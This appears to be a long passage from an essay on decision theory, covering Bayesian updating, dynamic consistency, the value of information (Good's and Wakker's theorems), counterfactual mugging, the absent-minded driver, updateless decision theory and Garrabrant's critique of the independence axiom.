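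Someone can also ignore everything outside the observed event and still break Bayes' rule. In *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023), people adopt the probabilities closest to their old ones among those that fit the news. One measure of closeness divides the lost probability equally among the remaining possibilities. After a fall, rain and no rain each get half of the 0.4 that belonged to steady readings, which gives 0.68 and 0.32 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. This rule satisfies separability, so it must violate dynamic consistency. The theorems don't cover events that had zero probability, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

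A betting argument reaches a similar conclusion. The philosopher David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose a walker will put the chance of rain at 70% after a fall, although their original probabilities imply 80%. A bookmaker sells them two tickets at prices they currently think fair:

- For 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, with a full refund if the needle does not fall.
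- For 6 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the needle falls.

If the needle stays put, the walker gets the refund and loses 6 cents. If it falls, they gain 4 cents on the second ticket but then sell the first one back for 70 cents, so they again lose 6 cents in all. The loss is certain only because the walker acts on the new probability when the bookmaker returns. A resolute walker who had planned to keep the ticket would refuse to sell. So this argument, like the money pumps, assumes that people make a new choice after each observation.

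In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) apply the distinction to statistics. Many statisticians now reweight hypotheses by a penalty for poor predictions instead of by the probability of the data under each hypothesis. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that this counts as conditioning only when the penalty is the negative logarithm of a probability, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. They argue that otherwise the new weights describe a way of choosing and should not be read as beliefs.

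### Choosers with several priors

People who don't settle on a single probability for each event may instead consider a set of probability distributions, or priors, and value each option by its expected utility under the least favourable one. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) shows how this leads them to abandon plans even if they apply Bayes' rule to every prior.

An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in an unknown mix. One ball is drawn. The chooser can take a safe option that pays 0.5 if the ball is amber or blue, or wait to hear whether it is green and, if it isn't, bet on one of the other two colors to win 1. If the ball is green, every option pays the same amount, which is 0 in one version and 1 in the other.

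| Plan | Worst-case value if green pays 0 | Worst-case value if green pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then bet on amber | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wait, then bet on blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Safe option | 1/6 | 1/2 |

When green pays 1, betting on blue is the best plan because blue and green together make up two thirds of the balls. But once the chooser hears that the ball is not green, amber has a chance of at least 1/3, while blue's chance could be zero. They then bet on amber, which is the worst of the three plans by their original standard. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the safe option, accepting 1/2 instead of 2/3.

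Green's payment affects the initial ranking of amber and blue, which violates the sure-thing principle, but it doesn't affect the later ranking. Siniscalchi points out that the reasoning also works in reverse. If someone's later ranking of amber and blue always matches their original ranking of the plans, and never depends on what green would have paid, then the original ranking can't depend on it either, which is what the sure-thing principle requires for this urn.

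Some sets of priors avoid the problem. Roughly, such a set must contain every combination of one prior's probability for the news with another prior's probabilities given the news. The set of priors for the urn does not. Under one prior the ball is certain not to be green, and under another it is certain to be amber if it isn't green, but combining them would make every ball amber. Adding such combinations would restore consistency, but the set would then include priors that contradict the known fact that 30 of the balls are amber.

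It may not even be clear which priors to keep. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2015), an investor named Kate has consulted three experts about whether the economy will grow, stand still or shrink. Then unemployment rises, which rules out growth. The first expert had given only a 5/12 chance of no growth, while the third had given 11/12. Kate could update all three forecasts, or rely only on the third expert, who predicted the news best. Kovach proposes a rule between these two, in which Kate drops the experts who gave the news a probability below some threshold. This can reverse her original preferences, but understandably, because the news is also evidence about the experts.

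Hanany and Klibanoff preserve dynamic consistency by letting updated beliefs depend on the original plan and the options that were available. The chooser with the urn could then still prefer blue after hearing that the ball is not green. Like resolute choice, this approach violates separability. Galanis notes that expected utility combines dynamic consistency and separability with a positive value for information, and that other preferences in general do not.

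### Why the later self should agree

Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the main justification for Bayesian updating, but each theorem assumes it as a premise. The theorems show how someone must update for their later preferences to be consistent with their earlier ones, but not why someone who has seen new evidence should be bound by the preferences they held before seeing it.

In ordinary problems, an expected utility maximizer acts the same way whether it conditions on what it observes and chooses afresh or follows the policy that was best at the start. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer conditioning to following the initial policy, which is the updateless way of choosing.

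This weakens the argument for independence that is based on choices made in stages. That argument assumes that the later self may ignore the branch that did not occur. The algebra above shows that ignoring it is harmless, but only for someone who ranks acts by a sum over states, and independence is one of the axioms that ensure such a ranking. Independence and ignoring the other branch fit together well, but someone who doubts both can't use either to establish the other. Garrabrant's complaint seems fair on this point.

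In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that uses conditional probability from the start. Its preferences are between propositions, such as "it rains" or "I leave the umbrella". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. For the walker, "I leave the umbrella" is worth 4, and "I leave the umbrella and the needle falls" is worth 2. Possibilities in which the proposition is false are left out of the average, so no terms have to cancel.

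The theory has no acts that match f inside E and an arbitrary act h outside it, so the sure-thing principle can't be stated in Savage's form. Its central axiom is instead that "A or B" lies between A and B in value when the two can't both be true. A natural assumption about the agent's later preferences is that, after learning E, the agent gives A the value that "A and E" had before. The axioms don't imply this, because they concern preferences at one time.

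### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximizes it. Suppose the choice is between a gamble with an even chance of utility 10 or 0 and a sure utility of 4. Someone who must choose without knowing the outcome takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 5. Someone who can learn the outcome first takes the gamble if the outcome is 10 and the sure 4 otherwise. Their expected utility before learning the outcome is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the information is worth 2.

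For the general proof, write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a after observation e. Before anyone looks, the expected utility of an act is its average over the possible observations:

EU(a) = sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e)

Let a* be the best act for someone who doesn't look. After any observation, a* is still available, so the best act at that point is at least as good as a*. Averaging over the observations gives

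sum over e of P(e) × (largest EU(a | e)) ≥ EU(a*)

The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize the country's total income. If it picks the best tax system for each state separately, the total can't be lower than under any single system for the whole country.

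Information has a positive value only if some result would change the choice. The barometer is worth 0.8 to the walker, the difference between 5.8 and 5. If staying dry with both hands free were worth 6 instead of 10, the walker would take the umbrella after either reading, and the barometer would be worth nothing. The gain of 0.8 is an average, since the needle sometimes falls before a dry walk.

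### Paying not to see the coin

Good's theorem does not cover the example chooser, who violates independence. If this chooser sets the switch before hearing how the coin landed, they pick B and hold 2B. If they hear the result first, they will pick 1A after tails, so hearing it amounts to holding 2A. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and will pay not to hear the result before choosing.

In the two-scale model, which values 2B at 0.45 and 2A at 0.425, the chooser would let their chance of $5 million fall from 45% to almost 42.5% to avoid learning something they could have learned for free. A naive chooser would listen, expecting to keep to 1B, while a resolute chooser could listen safely and then take 1B.

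The chooser stays ignorant as a way to commit to 1B, not because they fear the news or find it hard to absorb. If the government in Ahmed and Salow's tax example also cares about inequality between states, choosing the best system for each state separately could make the country as a whole worse by the government's own standard. The chooser similarly cares about how outcomes are spread across the possibilities, and a choice made after tails leaves out what would have happened on heads. Siniscalchi shows that declining information makes sense for a sophisticated chooser when declining it also limits their future options.

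Many people think that refusing free information is plainly irrational, and so count this against violating independence. Ahmed and Salow partly resist this objection by pointing out that evidence that doesn't settle a question can move someone's beliefs away from the truth. Expected utility theory implies that the possible benefits always outweigh that risk, but a person who is averse to risk in ways the theory forbids may weigh them differently. This defence is less convincing in the coin problem, where the news is never misleading and is harmful only because of the chooser's own later choice.

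### Wakker's theorem and its critics

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved that the coin problem is typical. Suppose someone prefers B to A, but prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. They can choose between the mixtures with or without first learning whether C has come up. If they learn that it hasn't, they will pick B, so accepting the information gives them the mixture of B and C, which they like less. Anyone who violates independence will therefore decline free information in some situation. Together with Good's theorem, this means that a person who satisfies the other axioms never declines free information if and only if they also satisfy independence.

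Wakker assumes that the chooser can't commit to A in advance and will choose B because they prefer it when the time comes. He does not assume dynamic consistency, which he says would have left the argument with no force. He does assume separability, so the argument doesn't apply to resolute choosers. He also requires that the news change only the chooser's probabilities. It must not alter what they want, frighten them or spare them a harder calculation.

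David Kelsey, an economist, tested this last condition with the example of a person who may have a gene that causes death at around 40. The person might refuse a genetic test because they don't want to live knowing they will die young, even if the result would not change what they could do. Wakker replied that the knowledge changes the person's utilities, so the case doesn't meet his condition. He had already conceded that readers might find this circular, since anyone who seems to violate independence can be said to have violated the condition on information instead. He suggested that those readers could treat the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision problems.

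Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, objected that the result depends on how the mixing is carried out. Wakker uses a single chance event for both mixtures. Suppose instead that 2A and 2B each have their own coin, and that the example chooser may hear both results before picking one. Each of the four combinations has a probability of a quarter:

- Both coins land tails, and the chooser takes 1A.
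- Only the coin for 2A lands tails, and they take 1A.
- Only the coin for 2B lands tails, and they take 1B.
- Both land heads, and they get nothing.

Overall, they have a 50% chance of $1 million and a 22.5% chance of $5 million. This is worth 0.65 in the two-scale model, compared with 0.45 for 2B, so the same chooser who would pay not to hear the result of one coin would pay to hear the results of two. With the second coin, the news is useful because it lets them avoid a lottery that has already failed. A person who violates independence therefore need not be averse to information in general. Wakker agreed, and replied that he had claimed only that there is some situation in which such a person would avoid information.

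### When expected utility maximizers should not look

Satisfying independence doesn't guarantee that a chooser will want information, because Good's proof has other premises. One is that looking changes only what the chooser knows. Kelsey mentions a person who refuses a cancer test because a positive result would prevent them from buying medical insurance. More generally, information can hurt someone if other people know they have it and respond.

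A second premise is that the chooser will condition correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that people often have good reason to doubt this, and that the doubt can rationally require them to turn down free evidence. Suppose someone looking at the result of the gamble that pays 10 or 0 has some chance of getting it backwards. If they did, they would accept the gamble when it pays 0 and take the sure 4 when it pays 10, for an average of 2. Looking would then be worth less than choosing blind if the chance of this mistake were above 40%.

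Ahmed and Salow argue against the assumption that an observation reveals exactly one of several mutually exclusive possibilities. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and consider these equally likely. A bookmaker offers two bets, one that the position is odd and one that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins.

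Before looking, the person gives each bet a 50% chance of winning and declines both. After glancing at a hand that points at 53, they give "even" a two-thirds chance, buy that bet and lose. They would lose at every position, because both neighbours of any number have the opposite parity. They can work this out in advance, so they should refuse to look.

Ahmed and Salow also give a version of the case in which the person can't avoid the loss by noticing which bet has become attractive and buying the other one. In this version, the person gets a slightly longer look when the hand is at an odd position, enough to read it exactly, but can't tell how long the look lasted. They will now always favour the bet on odd, so they can't infer anything about the hand's position from their preference. They win 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents half the time, which is still worse than not betting.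 Some philosophers deny that people can have evidence without knowing what it is. If they are right, the example fails, but then Good's theorem depends on a disputed claim about perception.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld collected further exceptions in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). Some involve sets of priors, and others involve probabilities that don't add up in the usual way over infinitely many possibilities. In an example of the second kind, two whole numbers are drawn so that each particular number has probability zero. Before looking, a person gives an even chance that the second number is larger. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many whole numbers are no larger, so once they see it they become certain that the second is larger. They know beforehand that they will then be willing to pay 90 cents for a $1 bet that they now value at 50 cents. Standard probability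 theory avoids the problem by ruling out such a draw.

In Jeffrey's theory, deciding to look can be bad news. If people with weak hearts tend to worry and so get tested, deciding to take the test raises the probability of having a weak heart. Sobel cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view that Good's theorem fails for theories of this kind but holds for the most general form of causal decision theory. Wakker said that he had not intended his result for Jeffrey's theory and that a version for it would be very interesting.

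Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice with a principle they call Conditionality, which is that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. The available policies include doing the same thing whatever the answer is, so anyone who picks the best policy can't lose by having the others available too. This argument does not use independence, and it does not require anyone to observe anything. A machine that read the clock and placed the winning bet would earn its owner 40 cents every time. The chooser in the example could likewise set a switch in advance to detect how the coin lands and give 1B after tails.

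## Thought experiments in which conditioning does worse

The walker with the barometer can condition on the reading and still carry out the plan that was best at the start. But people who condition can do worse than people who choose a whole policy and follow it, judged by the probabilities both held beforehand. This can happen when the outcome if a coin lands one way depends on what the chooser would do if it landed the other way, or when the chooser may face the same decision twice without knowing it. Writers on LessWrong built a decision theory around such cases in 2009, and Garrabrant's objection to expected utility grew out of that theory.

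### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines Omega, a being that can predict what anyone would do and always tells the truth. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails. A person hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails. Should they pay?

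If money stands in for utility, the two policies have these values before the toss:

- pay if asked: 0.5 × (-$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- refuse if asked: $0

Conditioning on tails reduces the probability of heads to zero. Paying is then worth minus $100 and refusing is worth nothing, so a person who conditions refuses. Omega foresees this, so it would have paid that person nothing if the coin had landed heads.

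Nesov rules out two ordinary reasons to pay. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that costs them $1,000 if they refuse to pay, but this person had no warning. They will also never meet Omega again, so they can't be paying to build a reputation. Omega's predictions don't need to be perfect. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whether the person would pay or refuse, paying is the better policy whenever 10,000 × (2q - 1) is more than 100, which means any q above 50.5%.

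The earlier algebra linking conditioning to the best plan doesn't apply here, because the outcomes on the other branch no longer cancel. After heads, an agent who would pay gets $10,000 and one who would refuse gets nothing.

The payer still satisfies independence. They compare an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000 with a guaranteed zero, and take the option with the higher expected utility. But they give up separability, because after tails they choose partly for the sake of an outcome that can no longer happen.

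Commenters under Nesov's post disagree about whether paying is rational. One asks readers to imagine that the coin lands heads and Omega tells them it would have given them $10,000, but foresaw that they would refuse to pay after tails. The commenter argues that they would then wish they were the sort of person who pays, and that the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when the coin lands tails. Another answers that the coin has already landed and nothing the person does now will bring them any money.

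*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a later theory with similar aims, supports the second commenter's side. Its example involves two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million only if a predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000 behind. Nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, but anyone looking at the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both. According to the critique, taking both boxes is rational, even though people who take one usually end up richer. On this view, the mugging shows that being irrational can leave someone better off.

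A symmetrical version, known as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, makes refusal look worse. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the person would also have paid had it landed the other way. Either way, someone who always pays gains $9,900 and someone who always refuses gains nothing.

But paying in this version doesn't require caring about the branch that did not occur. A person who sees heads may think that they would reason the same way after tails. If so, paying is good evidence that Omega will give them $10,000 in the real world. Nesov's original is a cleaner test because a person who pays after tails can expect nothing back.

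### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning the trip home from a bar late at night. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If the driver passes both, they will spend the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and the driver knows that they won't remember whether they have already passed one.

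The driver therefore has to follow the same rule at both exits. If they continue with probability p each time, they get home with probability p(1-p) and reach the motel with probability p². The expected payoff is 4p(1-p) + p², or 4p - 3p².

| Chance of continuing at each exit | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4/9 | about 1.19 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | about 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 |

The best rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. The driver would get less by always exiting or always continuing.

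The driver's preference for randomizing is consistent with independence, which implies that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both of them. To mix the two fixed rules, the driver would toss a coin once in the bar and then either always exit or always continue, which is worth only 0.5. The driver instead randomizes separately at each exit, which gives them a chance of getting home that neither fixed rule offers. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver's preferences between lotteries over final payoffs satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and nothing in the problem conflicts with that.

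The trouble starts on the road. Suppose the driver has adopted the best rule and arrives at an exit. They reach the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so over many trips 60% of their arrivals are at the first. If they take 0.6 as the probability that they are there now, and look for the best p from this point on, they will maximize

0.6 × (4p - 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 - 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, so the driver wants to abandon the plan, even though their preferences haven't changed and they always knew they would reach an exit. The only rule they won't want to revise at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9. That rule is worth about 1.19, so a driver who insists on it loses about a tenth of what the best plan offers.

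The formula goes wrong because it counts a trip once for each exit the driver reaches, although each trip has only one payoff. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) calls this double counting.

In an earlier paper also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ but that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a solution they developed with help from Aumann. A driver who arrives at an exit decides only what to do there, and assumes they will follow the original plan at the other exit. Exiting is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Because the two are equal, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

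Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, asks why the driver should use the more complicated test when they could simply recall or recompute the best plan and carry it out. The test also fails when the driver can't randomize. If they plan always to continue, they think each exit is equally likely, so exiting just this once is worth 2, while continuing is worth 1. If they plan always to exit, they know they are at the first exit, where it would be better to continue just this once. Neither plan passes the test, but a driver who compares whole plans still chooses to continue.

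Bets cause similar problems. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a fair coin decides whether the driver will pass one exit or two. At an exit, the driver could think the two sides are still equally likely, or could count arrivals and give the one-exit side a probability of 1/3. Suppose someone at every exit offers a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-exit side and loses $1 on the other. A driver who thinks the sides are equally likely accepts each time, and so has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. A driver who counts arrivals declines. A driver who chooses between policies also declines, because always accepting has an expected value of minus 45 cents. They can calculate this without deciding which probability is correct at an exit.

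In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, I. Gilboa argues that we can and should describe decision problems so that nobody meets the same decision twice on one path, and that the paradox then disappears. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves point out that Savage's states must not depend on what the chooser does, and that being at the second exit depends on what the driver did at the first. So the case mainly shows that conditioning can fail where Savage's theory does not justify it.

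### Not knowing where or when one is

In mid-2009, Wei Dai argued in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that independence doesn't make sense for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is rather than what the world is like. When one is uncertain what the world is like, only one of the possibilities is real, which is a reason to value each separately. When one is uncertain which of two places in the same world one is in, both places are real, and the value of what happens in one may depend on what happens in the other.

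In Wei Dai's example, a person is copied while asleep. The original and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The person wants at least one of the two to get a working vaccine. If only one vaccine works and each is equally likely to be the one, pressing A or B succeeds half the time, while pressing C always succeeds.

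If we treat "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B" as outcomes and mix them according to the chance of being the original, the person's preferences violate independence. They prefer the original to get B if the copy is getting A, and A if the copy is getting B. Independence doesn't allow a preference about one part of a mixture to reverse when the other part changes.

The violation disappears when an outcome describes what happens to both people. "Both get A" and "both get B" each have an even chance of success, while "one gets each" is sure to succeed. Button C therefore has the highest expected utility, and the calculation doesn't use the probability of being the original. Wei Dai notes this but draws a different lesson, that the probability of being at a location may have no clear meaning for a theory of choice.

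A game in the comments under the post makes the arithmetic clearer. A player enters a room with two buttons, X and Y, presses one, forgets doing so, and then enters again. Each press of X pays $100 with probability p, and each press of Y pays $150 with probability p unless Y has already paid. The player can't tell the visits apart, so they press the same button both times.

- X is worth 2p × $100.
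- Y is worth (2p - p²) × $150, since it can pay only once.

Y is better than X if p is below 2/3 and worse if p is above it. At p = 0.5, Y is worth $112.50 and X $100. At p = 0.9, Y is worth $148.50 and X $180.

Independence doesn't favour Y for every p, even though $150 is better than $100. It compares two mixtures with equal weights, and X and Y don't pay with the same probability. On a visit picked at random, Y pays with probability p × (1 - p/2), because it may already have paid. The player still ranks total winnings by their expected value.

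Nesov, replying to Wei Dai, illustrated the general pattern with two players who each have three options, which gives nine possible combinations. Assigning a utility to each combination can express any preference about how the players' choices fit together, but assigning utilities to each player's options separately can't. The vaccine problem looks like a failure of expected utility only if we insist on assigning utilities separately.

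Nesov also went further than Wei Dai and held that independence is only an approximation for any kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade. Suppose a coin decides which of two agents will exist. Each can produce a small benefit for itself or a larger one for the agent that would have existed instead. If both predict each other well and help each other, each has a higher expected utility before the toss than if both were selfish. One commenter refused this trade because the game is over once the coin has landed, which is also why people refuse Omega. Even if one accepts the trade, the calculation still compares expected utilities, but for joint strategies instead of separate acts.

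### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai set out a theory for these cases in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post about how an AI should choose. The post describes the AI as a program that receives an input containing all its memories and observations and must produce an output. Other programs may run the same decision procedure or predict its results, so the AI considers what would follow, everywhere the procedure runs, if the procedure gave a particular output for that input.

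In the counterfactual mugging, the AI's answer determines both whether it hands over $100 when asked and what Omega predicts if the coin lands the other way. The AI weights the result for each side of the coin by one half and adds the two. Because it never sets the probability of the other side to zero, it pays if Omega is accurate enough.

An updateless chooser still uses evidence. In another example from the post, an AI draws balls without replacement from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and before each draw it states the probability of red. Its goal is to maximize its average score under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, the best policy then assigns red a probability of 4/9, the same as conditioning does.

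McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a version that picks a whole policy before any input arrives. For each policy f, it computes

EU(f) = sum over histories E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the AI follows policy f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The AI finds the policy with the highest expected utility and then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input received. The formula is consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It also gives the best plan for the absent-minded driver, provided the driver can receive a separate random number as input at each exit.

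Much of the theory's appeal comes from a wish for stability. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the mugging reveals a dynamic inconsistency in the two most common decision theories, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, the latter of which ranks acts by how good the news of choosing them would be. Followers of either theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, but if asked before the toss, they would see the value of agreeing to pay. An AI with a dynamically inconsistent theory has an incentive to rewrite itself, which the entry describes as risky.

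Wei Dai's original post relies less on expected utility than McAllister's formula suggests. In it, the AI has preferences over lists of histories, with one history for each way the universe might be. If what the AI wants to happen in one possible universe never depends on what happens in the others, these preferences reduce to a probability for each universe and a utility for each of its histories. Dai treats this as a special case. An AI could also care about the distribution of good outcomes across possible universes, a kind of concern that the independence axiom rules out.

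Wei Dai used expected utility for a different reason. An AI can't work out every mathematical consequence of its output, so it needs some way to choose while unsure about mathematics. Wei Dai asked readers to consider expected utility a "temporary placeholder" for this, and wrote in a March 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that the problem was, as far as they knew, still open.

### Garrabrant's argument

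Garrabrant made the argument in a comment on LessWrong in December 2022, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes and ranks among the most important things written there on the subject. It begins by calling the concept of expected utility maximization a mistake, and it takes Yudkowsky's penny trades as an example of where the mistake occurs. With its steps written out, the argument is:

1. Every argument for expected utility assumes or implies that after an observation, the chooser stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently.
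2. Reflectively stable agents, meaning those that would not choose to change how they decide, do not stop caring about those worlds.
3. So the arguments for expected utility, and for independence in particular, give reflectively stable agents no reason to accept it.

Garrabrant later clarified that rational agents may have utility functions but don't have to. This is still a stronger claim than the familiar one that real people's choices don't fit any utility function, because it implies that the theory is mistaken even about ideal agents. Garrabrant expressed most confidence that anyone who finds the usual kind of argument for independence convincing should also find it a convincing reason to update and forget the other worlds, and would therefore not be reflectively stable.

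Someone objected that Yudkowsky's coin example has no Omega, so nothing the chooser does after tails can affect what happens after heads. Garrabrant agreed that the mugging isn't directly relevant to the coin, but argued that the penny trades rely on a step that people reject in the mugging, so those people should at least be open to agents that reject it in both cases.

The coin problem, like the mugging, supports the second premise, but it doesn't need a predictor. The example chooser, who prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, would like to make sure before the toss that they will take 1B after tails. If they could rewrite how they decide, they would make themselves keep considering the heads outcome even after tails. Someone who already maximizes expected utility has nothing to fix in the coin problem, and has a reason to change only if they expect to meet something like Omega.

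The timing of the rewriting also matters. A commenter under Wei Dai's post on indexical uncertainty proposed that someone who has just seen tails should keep the $100 and then, if they expect more games of this kind, rewrite themselves to pay in future. That person would be stable from then on, but would never pay for a coin that landed before the change. Nesov replied that a person could have adopted any such rule earlier, with an instruction to apply it only if tails came up. This shows that adopting the rule earlier would have been better, but not why someone who failed to do so should act as if they had. Premise 2 therefore supports paying Omega only for people who already judge policies from the standpoint before the toss.

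Even if both premises hold, it follows only that independence lacks support, not that a rational agent should ever violate it. None of the thought experiments is an example where one should, since the payer, the driver and the button player all rank final outcomes by expected utility. A different commenter thought the mugging did break independence. Let P be paying $50, N be not paying, and M be winning $1 million if one would have paid and nothing otherwise. People prefer N to P, yet prefer an even mixture of P and M to an even mixture of N and M. But M's payoff depends on whether one would pay, so the two mixtures contain different lotteries under the same name, as the commenter recognised. Independence covers only mixtures with the same third lottery.

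*On The Independence Axiom* therefore overclaims when it says that updating on an observation is formally the same as the branch-by-branch evaluation in the independence axiom. McAllister's formula evaluates policies branch by branch, weighting each history separately, but never updates. An agent can accept independence for policies and still take into account the branches that did not occur.

Garrabrant accepts that updateless agents can be like this. If an agent's preferences between lotteries happen to satisfy independence, it has a utility function. But an updateless agent could equally have a complete ranking of lotteries that violates independence. Each policy leads to some lottery, and the agent would pick the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. Garrabrant sees no good argument that such an agent needs a different ranking.

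### An argument without later choices

The first premise is that *every* argument for expected utility assumes or implies that choosers stop caring about unrealised worlds. This is true of the penny trades, Hammond's derivation and the money pumps, which all rely on separability. But Samuelson's defence of independence involves no observation, and neither does the most careful defence on LessWrong, Benja Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012).

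Fallenstein found Yudkowsky's penny-trade argument incomplete, because someone might violate independence only when nobody could exploit it. Fallenstein instead imagines a genie, a perfect reasoner that chooses on a person's behalf. The genie picks one complete plan, a table that lists what to do in every possible situation, and never reconsiders. An updateless chooser does the same, so if this argument works, it should work for Garrabrant's agents too.

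The argument for independence starts with a bet. Omega will toss a fair coin on Saturday, and a person has to bet on a side now. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is also a 3% chance that Omega has left on urgent business, in which case the person will probably get a book whichever side they chose. They would bet on heads if they knew Omega was still around, and they wouldn't care which side they chose if they knew it had left, so they should bet on heads now.

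Fallenstein compares this to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would raise a person's confidence in a hypothesis and the other would leave it unchanged, they should already be more confident in it. Likewise, if one result would make a plan more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, they should already find it more attractive.

The rule about evidence is a theorem, because a person's present probability for a hypothesis is the average of the probabilities they would have after each result. The rule about plans follows only if the attractiveness of a plan is also an average over results, which it isn't for the example chooser. They violate no law of probability by preferring 1A to 1B when those are the only options but preferring "1B if tails" overall, even though the plans don't differ if the coin lands heads.

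The comparison also depends on imagining how attractive each bet would be to someone who had learned that Omega was still around, and on assuming that this person would no longer weigh the possibility that Omega had left. Someone who still ranks whole plans would keep the same ranking after learning this. They can agree that a plan should not become predictably more attractive and still reject independence. Garrabrant's first premise fits this part of Fallenstein's case fairly well, even though nobody in it observes anything.

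The post gives a second argument that the premise doesn't fit. Outcomes already contain everything the person cares about, so a consistent aim should depend only on features of the world, and what could have happened instead isn't one of them. Fallenstein applies this to a parent who has an old car to give to one of two children. Like the grandmother with the trip around the world, the parent would rather toss a coin than choose, and can count the toss as part of the outcome. But suppose the parent would prefer a coin to asking the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher who behaved better, even though each child's chance is one half either way. Then the parent cares about how the decision is made, not only about the probabilities.

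This second argument concerns what is worth wanting, and neither it nor its conclusion requires anyone to disregard unrealised worlds after an observation. Someone whose ranking of policies satisfies independence for Fallenstein's reasons can still pay Omega after tails, so Garrabrant's "every" is too strong. Fallenstein's premise is open to dispute, however, because the chooser in the example does care about the spread of possibilities and values certainty in itself. Fallenstein says that something has gone terribly wrong if a person wants to steer towards a probability distribution instead of an outcome. People who already find independence plausible will probably agree, but the claim is close to a restatement of the axiom.

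*On The Independence Axiom* concedes too much here. It accepts that independence is very nearly trivial for a genie that surveys all plans at once, and replies that real agents live in time and can't do that. But the essay also uses updateless choosers as evidence against independence, and they survey all plans at once too, so if independence were trivial for the genie, it would be trivial for them. The better reply is that a genie can pick its favourite plan using any ranking of lotteries, including the example chooser's.

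Fallenstein ends by asking whether it matters if the genie picks a complete plan once or chooses step by step. One commenter answered that the results would be identical and that choosing step by step would need far less computation. Another pointed to the absent-minded driver problem.

### Coherence and the starting point

Nesov, whose counterfactual mugging did much to start this line of thought, accepts only half of Garrabrant's conclusion. He argues that preferences are coherent when choices in many situations are consistent with one another, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require. An updateless agent makes only one choice, of a policy, in a single situation, so it has no other choices to compare with that one. Testing its coherence would mean asking what it would choose if most policies suddenly became unavailable and it updated on that fact, which never happens. Garrabrant agreed,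 and added that this makes it odd to state updateless decision theory in terms of expected utility.

But Nesov thinks that any decision theory should have some kind of coherence, and that pure updatelessness lacks it. Expected utility theory has the opposite flaw of relying on updating without justification. Since both are incomplete, Nesov argues, neither can refute the other, and expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness.

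Fallenstein had considered a similar worry about asking how someone would choose in situations they will never face. *Why you must maximize expected utility* answers that people can't work out a complete plan for their lives, so they need general principles, and a principle has to cover more than one case. This seems a good reason for people to care about coherence, but it is a weaker reason for an ideal agent that can choose the whole plan at once.

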